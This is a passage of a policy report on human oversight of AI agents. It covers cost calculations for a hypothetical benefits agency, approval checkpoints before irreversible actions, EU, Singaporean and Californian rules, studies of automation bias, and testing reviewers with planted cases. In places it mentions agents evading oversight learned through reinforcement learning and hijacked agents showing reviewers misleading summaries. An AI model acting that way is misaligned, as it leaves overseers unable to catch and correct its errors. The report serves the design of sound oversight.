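The benefits agency could delay its suspensions instead of repairing them afterwards. Suppose it gives every claimant 14 days' notice, keeps paying in the meantime, and corrects half of the 400 mistaken proposals to suspend payments before they take effect. Claimants would avoid 200 × €1,500 = €300,000 of harm a year.

The agency would also pay the 3,600 people whom it was right to suspend for another 14 days. At €20 a day, that comes to €1,008,000. Payments to the other 400 do not count as a cost, because the agency owes them that money anyway. The notice period is therefore worthwhile if

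(1 − r) × €1,008,000 < €300,000

where r is the share of the extra payments that the agency later recovers. It has to recover about 70%. If it recovers 80%, it loses €201,600 and the overall gain is €98,400 a year. If it recovers only 60%, it loses €403,200, which is more than the harm it prevents.

The agency replaces an action that claimants may never recover from with one that it can mostly reverse itself. This shifts costs from claimants to the agency. Claimants gain €300,000, while the agency loses €201,600 and has to send the letters. If each of the 4,000 notices cost €20 to handle, the extra €80,000 would use up most of the €98,400 net gain. An agency that considered only its own budget would refuse the change unless the law made it pay for the harm its wrong suspensions cause.

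The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the notice corrects. If the letter left out the main reasons and only 100 claimants could show that the agency was wrong, the agency would have to recover about 85% of the extra payments to break even. A more accurate AI system also makes notice harder to justify, because more of the extra money goes to people who are not entitled to it. But if one in five proposals were wrong and notice still corrected half of those, recovering about 33% would be enough.

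A shorter notice period might work better. If 150 of the 200 corrections came in the first week, seven days' notice would prevent €225,000 of harm and cost €504,000 in extra payments. If the agency recovered 80% of those payments, the net gain would be €124,200, which is more than the gain from 14 days. The agency could test this by trying both periods on randomly chosen cases and recording when people reply.

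The agency should also record how it gets the money back. Many people who have just lost their benefits will have little to live on, and demanding €280 from them at once could cause the same arrears and evictions that the notice was supposed to prevent. Collecting the money in small instalments would reduce that risk, although the agency might recover less of it.

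## Placing human decisions before irreversible actions

Backups, notice periods and spending limits make many mistakes repairable, but some actions cannot be undone, however much an institution spends. Someone has to catch mistakes in those actions before the system carries them out, so a baseline has to specify which actions must wait for a human decision.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | How it works | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
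|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every action | The system waits for a person before each step | Any mistake the person recognises | Mistakes the person approves, and harm from waiting |
| Approval at set points | The system works alone but waits before listed actions | Recognised mistakes in the listed actions | Irreversible actions that nobody listed |
| Monitoring with intervention | The system acts while a person watches and can stop it | Later steps of a task that is going wrong | Effects that become permanent before the person reacts |
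| Later audit | A person reviews the records afterwards | Repetition of the same mistake | The original harm, if nobody can undo it |

If an agent needs approval for every action, one task may require hundreds of approvals, and someone who has approved 200 harmless steps may barely look at the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can instead show the user a complete plan to edit and approve before it starts. This requires fewer decisions, but the agent may discover something halfway through that makes a planned step a mistake. An irreversible step should therefore need its own approval, even when it is part of an approved plan.

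Monitoring prevents irreversible harm only if the supervisor can react before the effect becomes permanent. Suppose an agent sends one wrong email a second to customers, and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and press stop. By then 20 customers have received the wrong message, unless the mail system delays sending.

An agent must also be unable to tamper with the controls for pausing, redirecting and stopping it, so Bengio and colleagues want these controls to work outside the agent's own reasoning. They also want milder options than termination, such as slowing the agent down or cutting it off from sensitive systems. These are useful when a sudden stop would leave a task half finished.

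Audits happen too late to protect the first people harmed. If auditors reviewed the hypothetical benefits agency's AI agent once a month, the agent would have wrongly suspended about 33 people before the first review. Audits are better suited to actions that staff can still correct once auditors find the mistake.

### What the general texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

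Article 14 mostly guarantees that people can intervene, and does not generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. Article 14 alone would allow the benefits agency's agent to stop payments by itself while a trained caseworker watched, provided she could step in and restart them, even if she did so too late to undo the harm.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watch list. At least two competent people, one of whom may be the system's operator, must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act requires this because a wrong match can have significant consequences, according to its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match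 could do especially serious harm in these areas.

Companies have had little official help in applying these duties to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, could teach an agent to evade oversight.

Singapore's guidance deals more directly with irreversible actions. The IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

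- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

The checkpoint for unusual behaviour can catch a dangerous action that nobody thought to list, which partly makes up for the main weakness of approval at set points. It would not catch a mistake the agent makes every day, because the mistake would look normal.

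An IMDA case study shows how an organisation might set different checkpoints for different actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. When a person approves file edits, that approval lasts for one session, while approval to run a particular command can be permanent. Permanent approval is risky because a later command may resemble the approved one but do more. CodeBuddy therefore asks for approval again if, for example, a command that used to fetch documentation now also writes an unexpected file.

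Principle 10 of Bengio and colleagues' report calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can gradually relax these approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, and can also use monitoring, review in batches or help from other AI systems. This approach makes sense for reversible actions, where early mistakes do little harm and staff learn from them.

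Such trust is much harder to earn for irreversible actions. If an agent makes n independent decisions in a row without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 flawless decisions, that upper limit is 1%. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 flawless decisions, and someone would have to check every one. The count should restart when the supplier changes the model. A good record of drafting letters is also poor evidence that an agent can safely delete files. A baseline could let institutions decide for themselves when to relax approval of reversible actions, but require a regulator's consent before they relax it for irreversible ones.

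### Dismissals, weapons and nuclear launch

California adopted a stricter rule for disciplining and dismissing workers when its governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it.

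This requires more than a signature, because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might avoid these duties by claiming that the software was only one of several factors. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation alongside other forms of relief, but that penalty may not deter a large company.

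SB 947 covers both discipline and dismissal, regardless of how reversible the decision is. An employer can withdraw many disciplinary measures more easily than it can make up for months of lost wages. The law omits hiring, promotion and other decisions that a broader bill, vetoed in 2025, would have covered. California chose a different test for medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

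UNESCO's Recommendation provides that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) criticised this wording as too weak and called for human decisions wherever AI might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The words "as a rule" also leave room for exceptions.

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon under this directive, it can select and attack targets without further intervention. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use in the field. The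 main human decisions can therefore come well before an attack, when officials approve the weapon and a commander chooses where and when to activate it. This may be the only workable arrangement for a system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds, but it may leave nobody able to notice that a particular target is a civilian aircraft.

Some nuclear powers have made firmer commitments. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers the information leaders receive. A president could personally decide to retaliate but do so because an AI system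 wrongly reported an attack.

| Text | Must a person decide before the action? | Force and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for biometric matches, with exceptions | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IMDA framework | Yes, at four kinds of checkpoint | Voluntary, last updated in June 2026 |
| Bengio and colleagues, Principle 10 | At points matched to the risk, fewer as reliability grows | Scientific report of July 2026, not binding |
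| California's SB 947 | Yes, if software is the sole or primary basis | Binding from July 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not for each target | Military policy, revised in January 2023 |
| Nuclear statements | Yes | Political commitments of 2022 and 2024 |

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

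Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In a separate manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. It also says that customers may review an agent's work in ways Anthropic cannot observe, which would make the true figure higher. Someone who is involved "in some way" has not necessarily approved the action.

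These percentages do not show whether anyone supervised the irreversible calls. About 8,000 calls appeared irreversible and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, so anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls could have been unsupervised. For a baseline, the number of calls that were both irreversible and unsupervised matters more than either figure alone.

The 0.8% may not hold for other kinds of work either. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and often undo changes. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, and it analysed each call separately, so it would have missed harm that arises only when calls are combined.

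Anthropic also studied how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for problems.

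Other factors could explain part of the change. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some experienced users may simply have changed a setting they disliked. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 17% of cases, for example, users interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

On the public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest calls but only 67% of the complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These requests help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they do not catch mistakes it makes confidently.

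Anthropic recommends that lawmakers not require approval of every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells agents that are more useful when they don't have to wait. Its study shows that experienced users move towards monitoring, but it did not compare how much harm occurred under monitoring and under approval, so it does not show that monitoring is as safe.

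The recommendation is still reasonable for the great majority of calls, which appeared reversible. It is not an argument against requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and Anthropic does not claim it is.

### How many hours review would take

The case for selecting approval points is clearest in working hours. Suppose a person needs two minutes to review each call in Anthropic's sample.

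| Calls that a person reviews | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 998,481 | 33,283 |
| 5% | 49,924 | 1,664 |
| 0.8%, the share that appeared irreversible | 7,988 | 266 |

Reviewing everything would take 21 people a year, at 1,600 working hours each. One person could review the calls that appeared irreversible in about seven weeks.

These savings depend on sorting the actions correctly. If the sorting missed one irreversible call in ten, about 800 would go ahead without review. False alarms are less dangerous, but they add work. If the system found every irreversible call but also flagged 2% of the others, people would have to review another 19,810 calls, and total review time would rise from 266 hours to about 930. That is still less than 3% of the time needed to review everything, so an institution can reasonably err on the side of review when it is unsure how to classify an action.

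Two minutes is probably too little time to review a decision about someone's income, though it may be enough for an email. If the benefits agency allowed 30 minutes for each of its 4,000 proposed suspensions, each of its 80 caseworkers would spend 25 hours a year on them. Giving all 100,000 screened files the same time would take each caseworker 625 hours. The agency therefore has time to review the suspensions carefully, but probably not every file.

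### Choosing the approval points

An institution should follow each task from start to finish and put a human decision before the first important effect that it could not undo. At the benefits agency, the AI agent could screen files and send 14 days' notice by itself, since a mistaken notice is fairly easy to correct while payments continue. A caseworker would have to approve the suspension before payments stopped, and decide again before the agency informed the housing office, because the landlord might act on the news. The payment system should reject any suspension without a caseworker's approval. If the agent attempted a kind of action that nobody had classified, it would have to wait.

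The reviewer needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a mistake, as well as the information, time and authority that the oversight duty requires. Her manager should not judge her by how many proposals she approves. The agency could borrow the EU's requirement for two people for the most serious decisions, such as a suspension that would affect a family already behind on its rent. Users may add approval points, but they should not be able to remove those that protect other people.

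For repetitive work, a person can sometimes approve limits in advance. The IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The limits cap the possible loss but don't ensure that each employee receives the right amount, so someone should still examine unusual payments.

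The IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. A caseworker should see the proposed action, the main reason, the evidence and which effects would be hard to undo. The request might read, "Suspend from 1 June because of a €1,900 payment in May. The claimant has not explained the payment. Rent is due on 3 June." She should also be able to open the full file and change the proposal, for example by asking for payslips first. For high-risk actions, the IMDA suggests requiring a written justification whether the reviewer approves or rejects the action.

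The agent should not be the only source of this summary. The payment system could fill in the name, amount and date directly from its records. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which a hijacked agent shows reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Such attacks would exploit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Separate tests are needed to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes even when they have good information.

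An approval should cover only the exact action the reviewer saw, and it should expire. If the agent changed the date or the claimant sent new payslips, the caseworker would have to decide again.

The IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. At the benefits agency, this means payments would continue until a caseworker approved the suspension. Suppose 100 proposed suspensions are waiting for a caseworker who is ill, and ten of them are wrong. Each day of delay costs the agency 90 × €20 = €1,800 in payments to people who no longer qualify. Suspending all 100 without review would cost the ten wrongly suspended claimants a total of €15,000 if nobody corrected the mistakes. Waiting is therefore cheaper for about eight days, provided the eventual review catches all ten mistakes. If the agency recovers 80% of the extra payments, waiting is cheaper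 for about 42 days.

The agency should set a much shorter deadline, such as two working days, after which the request goes to another caseworker. Silence should not count as approval of an irreversible action, except in emergencies where waiting is more likely than acting to cause irreversible harm. The institution should decide on these exceptions beforehand, and an auditor should review each use.

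The agent can put the proposed suspension in a queue for a human decision and screen other files in the meantime. Any step that depends on the decision has to wait, so the agent could draft the message to the housing office but not send it. If a human approves the suspension, the agent should check that the facts haven't changed before it acts.

The queue also needs a limit. The agency normally receives 16 proposals per working day, which take eight hours to review at 30 minutes each. If a software update raised the number to 60, the reviews would take 30 hours of staff time a day, and reviewers might start approving proposals after a glance. The agent should stop adding proposals when the queue is full, and staff should find out why the number rose before they let the agent continue.

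## Testing whether human oversight works

A caseworker at the benefits agency could have the full file, half an hour to review it and the power to refuse, and still approve a wrong suspension. How often that happens depends on how people behave once a machine has proposed an answer. Research on this behavior is discouraging, so a baseline should require institutions to measure how often their reviewers make this mistake.

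### What a reviewer needs

The baseline's oversight duty requires that a reviewer have information, time and authority. She also needs the competence to interpret what she sees, and she must be able to refuse a proposal without suffering for it. An outsider can often tell when one of these conditions is missing.

| Condition | At the benefits agency | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The caseworker can open payslips, bank records and earlier letters | She approves cases without opening the file, or her notes repeat the system's summary |
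| Competence | She knows the eligibility rules and the system's usual mistakes | Experts who re-examine her cases often disagree with both her approvals and her refusals |
| Time | She can read the evidence before she decides | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read a file, or she misses more errors when the queue is long |
| Authority | Her refusal keeps the payment going | Managers routinely overrule refusals, or she needs a supervisor's consent to refuse but not to approve |
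| No penalty for disagreeing | Refusals do not count against her | Staff who refuse more often get worse appraisals, or tell an outside interviewer about cases they wanted to refuse |

Official texts tend to cover only part of this list. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", and none defined the word precisely. Those seven suggested that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. An agency could formally meet the first two conditions while giving its reviewers two minutes per case.

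### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when approving or refusing an application.

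In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This worked well when the person was better at the task than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. When the same researchers asked people to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

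This is a problem for human oversight, since institutions often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff. This evidence suggests that a reviewer is more likely to make the decisions worse in those cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with newer technology when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict what would happen in a particular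 office.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight, because it may count every mistake equally. The agency's system is right in 3,600 of its 4,000 proposals, or 90%. If caseworkers stopped 240 of the 400 wrong suspensions but also refused 300 justified ones, accuracy would fall to 88.5%, even though claimants would avoid €360,000 of harm. A regulator therefore needs to know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

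### What happens when the AI is wrong

Experiments on automation bias study how people respond when a machine gives bad advice, the cases that matter most for oversight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

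The readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, though experience protected them somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, noting that the researchers simulated the AI system. The study also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so some of the gap could come from correct suggestions helping the readers.

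A smaller study did compare readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The table shows how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Correct mammogram ratings, AI right | Correct mammogram ratings, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
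|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False findings strongly influenced the least experienced readers but did not change how often the most experienced ones called a scan unremarkable. The samples are too small to conclude that experts are immune. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, and the most experienced group in the mammography study had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

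Oversight can fail even when people do not defer to the machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether overseers prevent discrimination. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

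Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. Participants picked up the system's bias even though they often didn't follow its advice. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

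The experiment used a simple game with a few euros at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a bank. The follow-up interviews help explain how a real employer might make matters worse. Participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers have little chance to improve if they never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

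### Review at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, reviewed claims. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

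All of that review would have taken about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one doctor described clicking through 50 in ten seconds. The company also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. The doctors had medical training and the formal power to decide, but they lacked the information and time to use either.

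One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would have been very weak evidence that its denials were correct.

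Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and rejected the claim that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Patients later sued, and the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable", as The Hospitalist reported. If the documents are accurate, the reported figures show that the doctors' signatures were no evidence that anyone had considered the patient, but they do not show how many denials were wrong.

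### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. The company thinks this suggests that many people click without reading. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, someone who read every request and refused the dangerous one and two harmless ones would also approve 97%.

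The approval rate becomes more useful when the institution knows how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot stop more wrong proposals than they refuse, so

catch rate ≤ (1 − a) / e

where a is the share of proposals they approve and e is the share that are wrong. At the benefits agency, where one proposal in ten is wrong, caseworkers who approved 97% could catch at most 30% of the errors. They would reach 30% only if every refusal were justified. If the supplier reduced the error rate to 1%, the same approval rate would set no limit at all.

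A high approval rate can therefore be a sign of a good system, but when errors are rare, reviewers might stop looking for them. With an error rate of 1%, each of the 80 caseworkers would see a wrong proposal about once every two years.

Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. Participants caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

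An automated check, which uses another AI model to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%), so adding a tired reviewer as a second check would have helped little.

The company sells this automated check and was announcing it as the new default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no project of their own to lose. But planting a known danger and counting who stops it is a much better method than interpreting a 97% approval rate, and another company could repeat the test.

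People may review more carefully when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some probably reject safe plans because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how often they catch unsafe ones. But it suggests that people do not approve everything out of habit, and that an institution might get more careful review by asking for one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones.

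### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green argues that human oversight policies are worse than ineffective because they legitimise systems that governments should not use. Some laws permit a controversial algorithm on condition that a person has the final say. If people cannot reliably correct the algorithm, its errors continue, while the promise of review reassures legislators, judges and citizens who might otherwise have demanded a better system or no system at all. Agencies and suppliers can then shift the blame for those errors to the reviewers.

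The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a tool for predicting reoffending was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. Studies of American courts have since found that judges often override such tools in harmful ways, for instance by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. Some judges were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

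Legislators might well reject a system that would wrongly suspend 400 people's payments a year at the benefits agency. They might approve it if they were told that a caseworker checks every case. If the caseworkers caught 10% of the errors, 360 people would still lose their payments, and the supplier would be under less pressure to improve the system.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed review. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. People have also intervened successfully when their autonomous cars were heading into danger, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine. The results from the bird experiment and the experienced aneurysm readers suggest that skilled reviewers can do well. Most of the arrangements studied did not divide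 the work to suit the strengths of people and AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for that last point in their 2026 analysis, where results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The agency's system could look for discrepancies between payment records, for example, while caseworkers established what each payment was for. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers say controlled trials are needed to show whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

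The evidence for other remedies is mixed. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study, lists several safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the study tested none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that explanations help people reject bad advice. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes its writers' own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and repeated practice.

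Forcing people to pause may not be enough either. Shi and DiFranzo, citing research by Buçinca and colleagues, say an interruption helps only if it makes the reviewer think rather than add another habitual click.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that human oversight can never work, but it gives no reason to assume that oversight works in a particular office. Green proposes that agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and obtain public approval before using it. Walter (2023) similarly argues for relying on human overseers only where they have been proven effective for the case at hand. A baseline could apply this by requiring institutions to justify a system by the errors that remain after review. An institution that has not measured what share of errors its reviewers catch should have to assume that they catch none.

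### Measuring the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop. If the benefits agency's caseworkers catch 60% of the 400 wrong suspensions, the remaining 160 cost claimants €240,000. If they catch 10%, the remaining 360 cost €540,000. The software, job titles and approval form could be the same in both cases.

The agency can estimate the rate by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows. Testers could copy old files in which a suspension later proved wrong, change the identifying details and return them to the queue with the system's original proposal. They could also alter a current file, for instance by adding a payslip that explains a large payment. The payment system must ignore any approval of a test case, so that no real claimant loses money.

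Suppose the testers plant 50 such errors and the caseworkers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but another 50 cases would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 46% to 72%. Applied to the 400 real errors, that means caseworkers probably stop between 185 and 290.

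This is precise enough to expose a review process that hardly works, but not to tell a 60% catch rate from 70%. If the caseworkers had caught only five of the 50, the interval would have been about 4% to 21%. A regulator could require the lower end of the interval to exceed a minimum, such as 50%. The agency would then fail with 30 out of 50 but pass with 120 out of 200, because the larger test narrows the interval to about 53% to 67%. This would give institutions with good reviewers a reason to run larger tests.

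Fifty cases are far too few to judge individual caseworkers. Even if each caseworker received five planted errors, the interval for the detection rate of someone who caught three would run from about 23% to 88%. The test measures the oversight arrangement as a whole, so managers should not use it to rank or punish staff. They should tell caseworkers that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are.

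The details of the test can easily distort the result:

- The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. Obvious mistakes would produce a flattering catch rate.
- Testers should spread them over several months. The agency normally receives about 80 proposals a week, of which eight are wrong. Adding all 50 in one week would raise the share of wrong proposals from 10% to about 45%, and caseworkers would have good reason to become suspicious.
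- The test also needs proposals that are known to be correct, because a caseworker who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%.
- Someone independent of the agency's managers and the supplier should choose the cases and count the results. Independent checking is uncommon in published descriptions of AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo found it clearly visible in only four of the 63 documents they examined.

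Planted cases cannot cover mistakes that nobody has thought of, so the agency should also have experts re-examine a random sample of approved suspensions. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong suspensions, about 4% of those they approve would be wrong, and a sample of 300 should contain about 13 errors. If they catch only 10%, the sample should contain about 27. Because this check finds real errors, the agency can also restore the payments that were wrongly suspended.

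The agency can use the same method to test improvements. It could randomly assign some caseworkers to write down their own conclusion before they see the system's proposal, and compare their catch rate with their colleagues'. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, it would need about 94 planted errors in each group. It should repeat the basic test whenever the supplier changes the model or the caseload rises sharply, because either could change what reviewers miss.

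### Why override rates and response times are not enough

Institutions may prefer to monitor how often reviewers override the system and how long they take, since software records both automatically. Neither measure shows whether the reviewers were right. A team of caseworkers that refused 240 wrong suspensions out of the 4,000 proposals, and no justified ones, would have an override rate of 6% and a catch rate of 60%. A team that refused 6% of the proposals at random would have the same override rate, but would stop only about 24 of the 400 wrong suspensions and block about 216 justified ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overrode the AI but did not prevent discrimination.

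Response times are informative mainly when they are extremely short, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A caseworker who has a case open for 30 minutes might be checking bank records, rereading the system's summary or eating lunch. A decline in response times is ambiguous too. The radiologists in the mammography study took less time per image as the experiment went on, which could reflect practice, fatigue or growing trust in the suggestions.

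Both measures are also easy to manipulate once they become targets. Staff can meet a minimum override rate by refusing a few harmless proposals, or a minimum review time by leaving a window open. The agency should still record both, because doing so takes little effort and a sudden change is an early warning. If the average review fell from 30 minutes to three after a software update, managers should plant new test cases that week instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

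## Weighing safeguards against speed and cost

A review that catches most errors can still be a poor use of money if errors are rare or easy to repair, and it can hurt people by delaying the system. Institutions therefore need a way to decide when a safeguard is worth having, and a baseline should specify whose losses they count.

### What safeguards cost

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to measure. If a 30-minute review costs the hypothetical benefits agency €15, reviewing all 4,000 suspensions proposed each year costs €60,000.

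Delay adds to this even when nobody is working on the case. Each day the 3,600 justified suspensions wait in a queue, the agency pays €72,000 to people who no longer qualify, though it may recover some of the money later.

Reviewers also block some correct actions. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of justified suspensions, or 180 a year, and the agency pays ten extra days of benefits each time before someone corrects the error, these refusals cost it €36,000 a year.

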